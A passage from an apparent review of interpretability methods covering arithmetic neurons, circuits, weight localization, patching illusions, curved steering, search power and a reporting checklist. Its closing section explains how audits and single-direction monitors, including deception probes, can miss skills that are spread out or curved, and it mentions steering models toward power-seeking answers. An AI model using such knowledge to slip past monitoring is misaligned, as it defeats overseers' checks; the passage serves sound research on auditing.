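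The researchers labeled each neuron by comparing the problems that activate it most with the problems that fit each rule. They counted an overlap above 60% as a match and found at least one matching rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The labels are therefore approximate, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves.

Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and did less damage to other problems. Removing neurons from several rules that apply to the same problem did much more damage. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen rule neurons had far less effect. As with the ten cues, the model can often do without one contribution but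 not without many.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

#### Loose rules or parts of an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", meaning a loose collection of rules instead of an algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with the helix that other researchers found in GPT-J, one of the same four models, unless the rules are fragments of something more orderly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that they are, based on a small exploratory analysis. For example, a neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 could belong to a part of the network that handles the last digit, and a neuron for results from 200 to 290 could belong to a part that handles the higher digits.

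Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes an addition module that separately computes the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, and represents each as a position on a circle. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0, 4 and 4. A neuron that responded to one position on one circle would match one of Nikankin and colleagues' remainder rules. The removal experiments can't show whether such a neuron is a loose rule or part of an algorithm like Goodfire's, because removing it would do similar damage in either case.

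Evidence from the weights is also ambiguous. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that arithmetic uses parts of the weights that resemble those used for memorized text, while logical reasoning uses parts unlike them. This favors the view that arithmetic relies on memorized rules, but according to the paper, the same parts could contain precise structure.

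The neurons that models use for arithmetic seem to serve more than one question format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a set of important neurons common to all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none.

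The researchers conclude that the formats share one mechanism, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. However, the copied activations came from layer 16 on, and a probe can read the answer from layer 19 on, so the copying may just have delivered a finished answer. The neurons also kept exactly the same types of rule in all three formats only 31% of the time.

Researchers have begun to look for partial rules in other tasks. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines candidate rules for comparing measurements, then tests how well each predicts the model's answers. Defining the rules first avoids reading them into the neurons afterward.

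### Parallel routes to one answer

Partial results can also affect the answer through separate routes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a dictionary of 30 million features to approximate what the model's neurons compute. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

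The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described carrying the 1, as schools teach.

Two routes can also lead to the same complete answer. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, which shows that the two-step route affects the answer despite the shortcut.

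A medical example is closer to the case of the ten cues. Researchers described to a model a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for these findings activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested a symptom of gallbladder disease instead. So weak cues can combine to activate a feature for the conclusion, and evidence that CLIP adds up cues would not rule out a San Francisco feature later in the network.

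The method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, without explaining how they arise. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since applied it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images. Tracing a model's response to a photo of San Francisco could show whether features for hills and bay windows lead to the answer directly or through a feature for the city.

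#### Many circuits for one task

A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, asked whether a task has only one circuit. They gave GPT-2 sentences to complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They used a program to search for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections.

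The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total. Both solved every example, but they shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues describe such overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

These results don't show that GPT-2 runs 20 independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit from the model left more than 90% of the second in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. So the second circuit can't take over while the model's other connections are present. The search program also chooses connections that produce the right answer in isolation, so it may assemble combinations that the intact model doesn't rely on.

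The 11 shared connections led to a circuit of only three connections, which was right 86.7% of the time by itself. The next table gives the full model's accuracy after the researchers cut some of those three.

| Connections cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The three connections form a chain from input to output, so cutting any one of them breaks it. Accuracy hardly changes after one cut, so the model must have another route, and a second cut must damage that route too.

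Different circuits for one task could also be an artifact of the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that search programs draw from a large set of interchangeable circuits, so differences between their results need not reflect different mechanisms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits found by two search methods on the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than circuits found by one of those methods on two different tasks (0.56).

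Averaging can also hide differences between examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure averages each connection's importance over all examples and returns one circuit, even if the model handles some examples differently. If CLIP recognized some San Francisco photos by the bridge and others by the houses, the averaged circuit would combine two mechanisms that may never work together.

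### How few weights a new skill needs

Activations differ from photo to photo, but the weights stay the same and must contain whatever the network has learned. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that a new skill can need surprisingly few of them. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa, which means that they continued its training on a specific task, such as judging whether a review is positive. Then they built a mixed model:

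mixed weights = original + γ × (fine-tuned − original)

Here γ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for all others. They searched for the smallest set of weights that still gave good performance on the task. With the larger training sets, changing fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the total, retained at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on each task. On the review task, the mixed model scored 92.4% and the fine-tuned model 92.3%. Choosing the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning worked much worse.

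The few thousand weights contain only the change that turns a general model into one that does the task. The rest of the model still supplies its knowledge of language. When the researchers set the other weights to zero instead of their original values, the model lost the skill entirely, even when they kept 90% of the weights.

Even that change isn't always concentrated in a few weights. The result held for models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent, a simple training method. With AdamW, a widely used alternative, no small set of weights worked well unless the researchers added a penalty on the total change. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) added a similar penalty to the search for the weights. Its results were similar to those of Panigrahi and colleagues' method on twelve language tasks, and better when combining eight vision skills in a CLIP model.

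CLIP's knowledge of places came from its main training, so no earlier model lacks only this skill. The retrained encoders from the Los Angeles experiment would be easier to study, because an investigator could copy small sets of their changed weights into the original CLIP and see how few weights are enough to distinguish the eight areas.

### Why locating a fact may not help to edit it

Panigrahi and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict where an edit will work. At layer 6 of GPT-J, where edits are usually made, facts that tracing located there more strongly were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13). One reason tracing predicts so little is that Hase and colleagues' main editing method works at almost every layer. It achieved 99% of the largest possible change at layer 6 and more than 96%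 at every other layer they tested except the last.

For example, the ten cues give Twin Peaks log-odds of 4.1, or a probability of 98%. An edit that made some layer subtract 5 from its score would lower that probability to 28%, even if the layer had contributed none of the cues.

Both findings therefore concern changes that are enough to produce a new behavior. A small change to the weights, made in any of many places, can redirect abilities that depend on much of the network.

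Hase and colleagues also tried to make the editing task resemble the tracing test. They scrambled the subject of the sentence, as in tracing, and edited the weights to restore the correct answer. Tracing then predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer remained a far better predictor. Therefore, locating a skill is most useful for editing when the test used to locate it closely matches the intended edit.

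### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts of the weights that do separate jobs, whether or not they coincide with neurons, attention heads or layers. It writes each table of weights W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term u vᵀ is a simple table of weights, and Δ is a small remainder. Given an activation x, a term computes the weighted sum v · x and multiplies the direction u by the result. If v · x is zero, the term contributes nothing for that input. The sum can have more terms than W has rows or columns, which allows for concepts in superposition.

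There are endless ways to write such a sum, so training looks for one in which each input needs few terms. Removing any combination of the unneeded terms must leave the output unchanged, which is a stricter test than removing them all at once. If one term adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing one shifts the score by 5, so both count as needed.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach. Later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it less computationally demanding, but still applied it only to small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presented the first decomposition of a complete language model. Its method, VPD, searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded terms and trains the decomposition to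 withstand it.

The model had four layers and 67 million weights. VPD used about 10,000 terms and needed an average of 205 for each token. Many terms in the attention layers covered several heads, so the method can describe work that heads do together, such as the character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers also edited terms by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions.

The decomposition is far from exact. With only the needed terms, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The resistance to damaging combinations was also limited. A 20-step search for the worst combination moved the predictions moderately away from the original's (a divergence of 0.83), but a 160-step search raised the divergence to 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance isn't desirable, but they consider the 160-step result a clear failure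 of robustness.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extended the approach to larger models. Their method, ASPD, links each term to a feature in the activations. It trains the terms to reproduce the output of their own table of weights, whereas VPD checks the output of the whole model. To test whether the terms have clear meanings, they showed a language model four texts that activate a term and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out, which guessing would get right 20% of the time.

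| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

VPD's scores come from a competing team that applied it to only one weight matrix per model, so they don't show how well its developers could make it work at this scale. ASPD's link to features also limits it, because a place too rare to get a feature may not get a term either.

Cao and colleagues also tested editing. They picked a feature at the output of the table, removed the terms that seemed to affect it most, and measured how much it changed compared with other features. In Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen feature as when they removed random terms. Locating the weights helped with editing them here, but the target was the direct output of the edited weights, whereas Hase and colleagues tried to change the model's final answer.

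By late 2026, Cao and colleagues had decomposed all 72 tables of GPT-2 small into 442,368 terms. In one layer, they traced a step from features for NBC and Fox to features for news in general. In Qwen-3-8B, they decomposed only one table, in the attention part of layer 17, so the result can't show how cues from different layers combine to produce an answer.

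## Testing what was found and what was not

A search through neurons, directions, curves, dictionaries or weights may find a structure that seems to carry the skill. Confirming this requires an intervention on that structure, because a structure can contain information that the network never uses. If the search finds no localized structure, researchers need to estimate how often it would have succeeded if there had been one to find.

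### Removing, patching and interchanging

The two-neuron layer from the beginning shows how the standard interventions work. San Francisco adds (1, 1) to the activation and night adds (1, −1), so a photo of San Francisco at night gives (2, 0). The candidate direction for the city is d = (1, 1)/√2, which has length 1.

To remove this direction from an activation x, the investigator replaces the component d · x with a fixed value m, as when removing a single unit:

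x′ = x − (d · x) d + m d

For (2, 0) and m = 0, the result is (1, −1), the activation of a night photo from elsewhere. The network then finishes its run from x′. If the direction carries the skill, accuracy on San Francisco photos should fall much more than when the investigator removes random directions, and accuracy on other concepts should hardly change.

Patching copies something in instead of taking it out. The investigator runs the network on a source photo and stores its activation h_s, then runs it on a base photo, whose activation is h_b. A patch of the whole activation replaces h_b with h_s. A patch along d changes only one component:

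h_b + (d · (h_s − h_b)) d

Removal tests whether the network needs the structure, and patching tests whether the structure is enough to change the answer.

An interchange intervention patches a network and compares its answer with a prediction. The investigator first writes down a simple algorithm with named intermediate values, such as "find the city, find the time of day, then choose the caption". Suppose the base is San Francisco at night and the source is a daytime photo from elsewhere. If only the city takes the source's value, the algorithm's answer is "elsewhere, night". Patching along d gives (1, −1), which matches. Copying neuron 1 gives (0, 0), the activation for "elsewhere, day", so it fails because it changes the time of day as well as the city. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of photo pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

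The two photos have to differ in more than the city. Otherwise the test can't detect a patch that also transfers other information, as most of the landmark swaps in the Qwen model did.

An investigator without a candidate direction can train one with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. DAS starts from a random direction or subspace and adjusts it until patching along it produces the answers the algorithm predicts.

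### When other parts compensate

Removing one part of a network can do little damage because another part takes over. Suppose part A adds 4 to the score for San Francisco, and part B adds 3 only when A is inactive. Removing A alone lowers the score by 1, removing B alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 4.

Language models contain such backups. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they removed the attention heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads that had contributed little began copying it. The three-connection circuit that Chen and colleagues found for the same task also had a backup route.

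One remedy is to remove candidates in groups. Another is to hold all later parts at the values they had in the unmodified run, so they can't change in response to the removal. In the example, B would stay at zero and the score would fall by the full 4. Holding the later parts fixed measures what A normally contributes, while letting them change measures how well the network performs without A.

Removal can also do too much damage, because it may create an activation that no real photo produces, so the comparison with random directions matters. Across photos, the activations should vary about as much along the random directions as along the candidate, since removing a direction along which they barely vary changes almost nothing.

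### Patches that wake a dormant route

A successful patch can also mislead. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 for San Francisco and 0 for everywhere else, but no later part of the network uses it. Neuron 2 is 0 for every real photo, but changing it would change the output. The network therefore uses neither neuron to recognize the city.

We can patch along d = (1, 1)/√2, using a San Francisco photo as the source and a photo from elsewhere as the base. Their activations differ by (1, 0), so the patch adds (½, ½) to the base. This raises neuron 2 to ½ and moves the output toward San Francisco. A probe along d also separates the two photos, so the direction passes both tests, but the patch works only by activating a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

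Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this illusion on the Mary-and-John task. They patched a direction among the neurons of one layer that distinguishes sentences by which of the two names is repeated. A table of weights turns these neurons' activations into the layer's output, and some directions have no effect on that output. The part of the patched direction that had no effect distinguished the two kinds of sentence much better than the part that could affect the answer. The illusion was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces than with single directions.

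Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply, arguing that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions under this definition. Their objection has some force, because a direction is not suspect just because the weights ignore part of it. In the smallest version of GPT-2, such a layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so a random direction has on average at least three quarters of its squared length in the part that the weights ignore.

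#### A part that does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a test that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. They compare every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on. In the two-neuron example, the whole patch adds (1, 0) and doesn't change the output, which exposes the illusion.

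They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w list how strongly the output responds to each neuron. A patch along d then changes the output by about

(w · d)(d · Δ)

Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole patch has an effect of 1. A patch along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the perpendicular patch has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole patch only because it leaves out the perpendicular part, which would move the output back. It doesn't isolate the concept better than Δ, which has an effect of 1.

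If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest possible effect of one direction, as a multiple of the whole, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

This maximum is 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°. Training that rewards a larger effect pushes the learned direction toward it. For movie reviews in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction that DAS learned at the last step before the output had 3.0 times the effect of the whole activation. In six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared across fourteen models.

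Inside the networks, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than the whole patch at most of the places tested. These included places where the whole patch had no significant effect, so a map of DAS results can mark a location that the network doesn't use for the task. Most of the extra effect came through changes in attention.

The comparison is limited because the sum rule is an approximation, and a whole patch at one position can itself overshoot, since the run then mixes parts of two inputs. In Pythia-410m, patching two words of a review had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Interchange intervention accuracy can also miss an overshoot because it only counts how often the answer changes as predicted, so a direction that barely flips the answer scores the same as one that pushes it three times too far.

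### Steering along a line and along a curve

If a network arranges a concept on a curve, an intervention should work better when it follows the curve. In the compass example, north is (1, 0) and south is (−1, 0). A straight path between them passes through (0, 0), which represents no heading, while a path along the circle passes through east or west.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For every pair of answers, they moved the activation from one to the other in 50 steps, once along a straight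 line and once along the curve.

Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the line, probability jumped between values that aren't neighbors, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day. The researchers measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it produces without intervention. The curve reduced this distance by a factor of 2.8 on average.

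They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages. However, they searched only within 32 of the 64 dimensions they had used to fit the curve. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer network, so it is less surprising that its activations have a shape similar to the outputs.

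Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, ran the same four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and found almost no advantage for the fitted curve. They added a third path that needs no labels for individual prompts and no known order of the answers. To find it, they trained a small network to place activations far apart when the model's outputs differ, then took the shortest path by that measure. The next table gives the deviation from natural outputs in both studies. Lower is better, but the two studies' scales aren't comparable.

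| Task | Wurgaft: line | Wurgaft: curve | Oozeer: line | Oozeer: curve | Oozeer: learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

A low deviation can also mean that the intervention did very little. In the second study, the line and the curve for weekdays ended at the same point, where the target day was the model's top answer for only 29% of pairs. With the learned path, it was the top answer for 76%. But the learned path replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation, while the line and the curve changed only a 64-dimensional part. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal. They also trained only one version of the network for each task, and the weekday data contain only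 49 different questions, each in 21 wordings.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. The researchers then tried to raise the predicted average from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Moving the activations along a straight line raised the average but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving them along the curve that the activations form kept the standard deviation close to 100. The study tested only lists of numbers, where the researchers know the right answer.

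Results are mixed for concepts without an obvious scale. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared steering along a straight line with steering along curved paths fitted to examples of a behavior, using two small language models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight line. The straight line did slightly better for accepting correction, with 21 points compared with 17. In open-ended answers scored out of 100, the straight line raised rudeness by 86 points and the curved method by 26, but in Phi-3.5-mini the curved method raised it by 100 points and the straight line by 61.

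Straight-line steering can also fail for reasons other than a curved code. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that models are extremely sensitive to small changes along a few directions, and that their response varies erratically from input to input. These directions accounted for only 1–5% of the squared length of a typical steering vector. Removing them from the vector improved open-ended answers in all 25 conditions tested, even though the steering still followed a straight line in almost the same direction. Investigators should therefore try this correction before treating the failure of straight-line steering as evidence for a curved code.

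A fair test of the proposed map of San Francisco would give both paths the same endpoints and change the same number of dimensions in each. The investigator would check that the endpoint makes CLIP choose the intended neighborhood before comparing the points in between. There is some evidence that the method extends to two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues had a model learn an arbitrary arrangement of words on a 5 × 5 grid from its prompt, and could move its answers along one axis with little effect on the other.

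### Why "it is encoded nonlinearly" can be empty

The claim that a network encodes San Francisco nonlinearly is almost empty without further detail, even if an investigator has found no direction for the city. CLIP is itself a nonlinear function that turns pixels into an answer, so by this standard the image file already encodes the city.

The same problem affects interventions. In an interchange test, the investigator can use an alignment map to translate the activation into a new list of numbers, swap some of them and translate the result back. A map that leaves the activation unchanged tests neurons, and one that rotates it tests directions and subspaces. A nonlinear map can test curves, but also much more.

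Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as images with a finite number of pixel values can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
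- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a layer with random weights gives four photos the activations 0.13, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.92, and the first and third show San Francisco. A map can list which activation belongs to which photo and look up the city. After a swap, it can look up an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The interchange test then succeeds every time, but only because of what the map looks up.

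Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate value, which recorded the order of the names. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to fully trained models with 31 and 70 million weights that can't do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

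Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss nonlinear codes, but those who allow any map will find whatever they look for. Even linear maps aren't entirely reliable, since Sutter and colleagues note that they sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that more flexible maps are more likely to find false pathways, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether its verb is singular. It adds that the network could still represent the real variable in some nonlinear form, so a spurious match doesn't show that the variable is absent.

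#### Limiting the map

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the map, mostly borrowed from earlier work on probes. One is to run the same map on a meaningless control task, as Hewitt and Liang did with random word labels. Another is to report accuracy at each level of complexity, from neurons to rotations to nonlinear maps of increasing size. If a one-layer map works on the trained network but only an eight-layer map works on an untrained copy, training has probably made the information easier to reach.

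A third approach penalizes the probe or map for its complexity by counting the bits needed to describe it. Labeling 1,000 photos as San Francisco or not takes 1,000 bits if half of them show the city. A complicated probe that takes 900 bits to describe, plus 50 to correct its errors, reduces the total only to 950. A simpler one that takes 100 bits, plus 150 for its errors, reduces the total to 250, so it must have found a real regularity.

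Testing nonlinear maps on new cases may be the most practical way to limit them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their maps had low accuracy. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn one from limited data that works on new inputs. As with probes, the training and test photos should come from different streets.

Choosing the shape in advance also constrains the hypothesis. A circle of weekdays or the nine-term helix for numbers has few adjustable parts, so it can fail to fit, and an intervention along it can give the wrong answer. The claim that CLIP places neighborhoods on a curved surface, where position predicts their coordinates, is of this kind. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) stated that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear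 code for a variable in this causal sense. The steering experiments of 2026 don't clearly provide one, because each curve lies in a flat subspace that a linear map could swap as a whole.

### How much a failed search proves

The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on the search's power, the probability that it finds a structure of a given kind if one exists. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a dictionary's activations contain a San Francisco feature, and the search finds 60% of the features that exist, which is about the share of London boroughs with a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. Out of 100 such cases, 50 have the feature, and the search finds 30 of them and misses 20. Assuming no false alarms, it also finds nothing in the 50 cases without the feature. The feature is therefore present in 20 of the 70 failed searches, so after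 a failure the investigator's estimate should fall from 50% to about 29%.

In general, a failure turns an initial belief p into

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

where s is the search's power.

| Power | Belief after failure, starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 47% | 78% |
| 60% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |

A search's power depends on the kind of structure sought. A search that examines single neurons may have high power for neurons and almost none for directions spread over thousands of them. If it finds nothing, that is good evidence against a San Francisco neuron but not against a San Francisco direction. The first row of the table covers cases where the tool could not have found the carrier even if it existed.

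A second failed search lowers the belief further, from 29% to 14%, if it also has 60% power and its misses are independent of the first search's. But misses are often correlated. For example, two dictionaries trained on the same activations tend to miss the same rare concepts. If the second dictionary misses everything the first did, the belief stays at 29%.

#### Measuring power

One way to measure the search's power is to plant signals. A colleague picks a random set of photos, adds a new direction to the network's activations on them, and doesn't reveal which photos or direction they chose. The investigator then runs the complete search, including the labeling and the rules for rejecting candidates. After many repetitions, the share of planted signals found estimates the power.

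The planted signals have to resemble the real target. A strong signal in half the photos is much easier to find than a faint one in one photo in 10,000. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, rarity alone made the best autoencoder miss more than half of the directions. The investigator should therefore vary the strength and frequency of the signals, and plant curves or combinations of weak features if the search is supposed to find those.

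Adding a direction to stored activations tests only whether the search can find information, because the network never learned to use that direction. To test the interventions as well, a researcher can train a copy of the network to rely on a known direction for a new skill, such as recognizing an invented landmark. The search should find that direction, and removing it should remove the skill.

Alternatively, the investigator can test the search on known concepts by taking places that already have a confirmed direction, hiding their labels and counting how many the search recovers. This uses the network's real representations, but it probably overestimates the search's power because the known concepts include those that were easiest to find. The places should therefore be about as common in the data as the target.

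A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a search detects signals. If the search finds 12 of 20 planted signals, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If the search then fails to find the signal it was meant for, an initial 50% belief that the signal exists could fall to anywhere between 38% and 18%. OpenAI's account of the San Francisco search gives no detection rate, so we can't calculate how much the failure to find a neuron should lower our belief that one exists.

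### A checklist for reporting "not localized"

An investigator who wants to report that a skill is not localized can work through these steps in order.

1. Define the skill and give its score on new cases, after ruling out shortcuts such as readable signs.
2. Name the kinds of carrier sought, such as neurons, directions or curves, and list the layers and positions searched.
3. Show that the information is there to be found. Patch the whole activation at each place searched and report how far the answer moves.
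4. Measure the search's power with planted signals or known concepts as rare and as faint as the target, and give the margin of error.
5. Report the best candidates and the reasons for rejecting them, next to the best candidates from random directions or a random dictionary.
6. Remove candidates in groups as well as singly, and measure the damage on the skill itself, with later parts both free to react and frozen.
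7. Compare the effect of any learned direction or subspace with that of the whole activation at the same place.
8. Before calling the code nonlinear, state which maps were allowed, then test them on new cases and on an untrained copy of the network.
9. If the claim is that many parts share the skill, predict how accuracy will fall as more of them are removed, and check the prediction on parts not used to make it.
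10. Word the conclusion to match the search, for example: "We found no single direction for San Francisco in layers 10 to 20, using a search that finds about 60% of comparable directions."

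## What audits built on localized features miss

An audit is a structured attempt to establish what a model can do or tends to do. Auditors rarely have time for every check listed above, so they often start from features or directions that someone has already found and labeled. This works well if the skill has its own feature or direction, but otherwise the audit can miss the skill and still look thorough.

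Suppose an auditor has to find out whether a model can identify the street in a private photo. They could read a list of the features active while the model processes such photos. They could monitor one direction associated with pinpointing locations and flag activations that move far enough along it. Or they could delete a location feature and check whether the model still finds the street.

### Reading a list of active features

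Hundreds of features can be active on a single token, so tools usually display only the strongest. Suppose a tool shows 15 features, the weakest with a strength of 0.3. If the model represents a street with a strength of 1 and the street has its own feature, that feature appears near the top.

If the same representation is instead an equal mixture of ten perpendicular features, each has a strength of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. All ten make the list, but as separate features such as steep streets, garage doors and street lamps. With an equal mixture of 100 features, each has a strength of 0.1 and none makes the list. A probe could identify the street equally well in all three cases.

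If the model represents something along a curve, dilution may fill the auditor's list with many overlapping features that have vague labels, like the ones for years ending in 7, and the auditor may dismiss them as noise. If the computation is spread out, the list may contain nothing about the location until a late layer, or until the model has written down its clues. In all these cases the auditor gets a long list of plausible labels, none of which looks alarming.

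### Watching one direction

An alarm of this kind computes the weighted sum d · x and goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold. It can detect a combination of features if their contributions are additive and the examples used to fit it contain the same clues as later cases. An alarm fitted to photos with readable signs may not go off when the model infers the location from plants.

Concepts whose values lie on a curve are harder to monitor with a single direction. Suppose the values lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and inputs unrelated to the concept score zero. The alarm's score is then the cosine of the angle between the current value and the direction d. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm goes off for values within 60° of d on either side, which make up a third of the circle. The threshold has to stay above zero to avoid constant false alarms, so no setting covers more than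 half the circle.

If the model adds up clues over many layers, an alarm on an early layer measures only part of the total and may stay quiet while the model uses the skill. The auditor would see an alarm that did well on its test examples and is now quiet, just as if the model never used the skill.

Even an accurate probe produces many false positives when the target is rare. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

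### Deleting a feature

If ten weak cues identify a place, deleting one of them barely changes the model's answer, as in the Twin Peaks example. Deleting all ten would remove the skill, but also the model's ability to describe a steep street or a garage door.

When information is represented along a curve, deleting one coordinate removes only part of it. In the compass example, suppose the network has to name one of eight headings and the auditor deletes the north-south coordinate. East and west can still be identified from the other coordinate, while the remaining six headings merge into three pairs. The network could still be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An auditor might report the drop from 100% as proof that they had located the skill, even though most of it remains.

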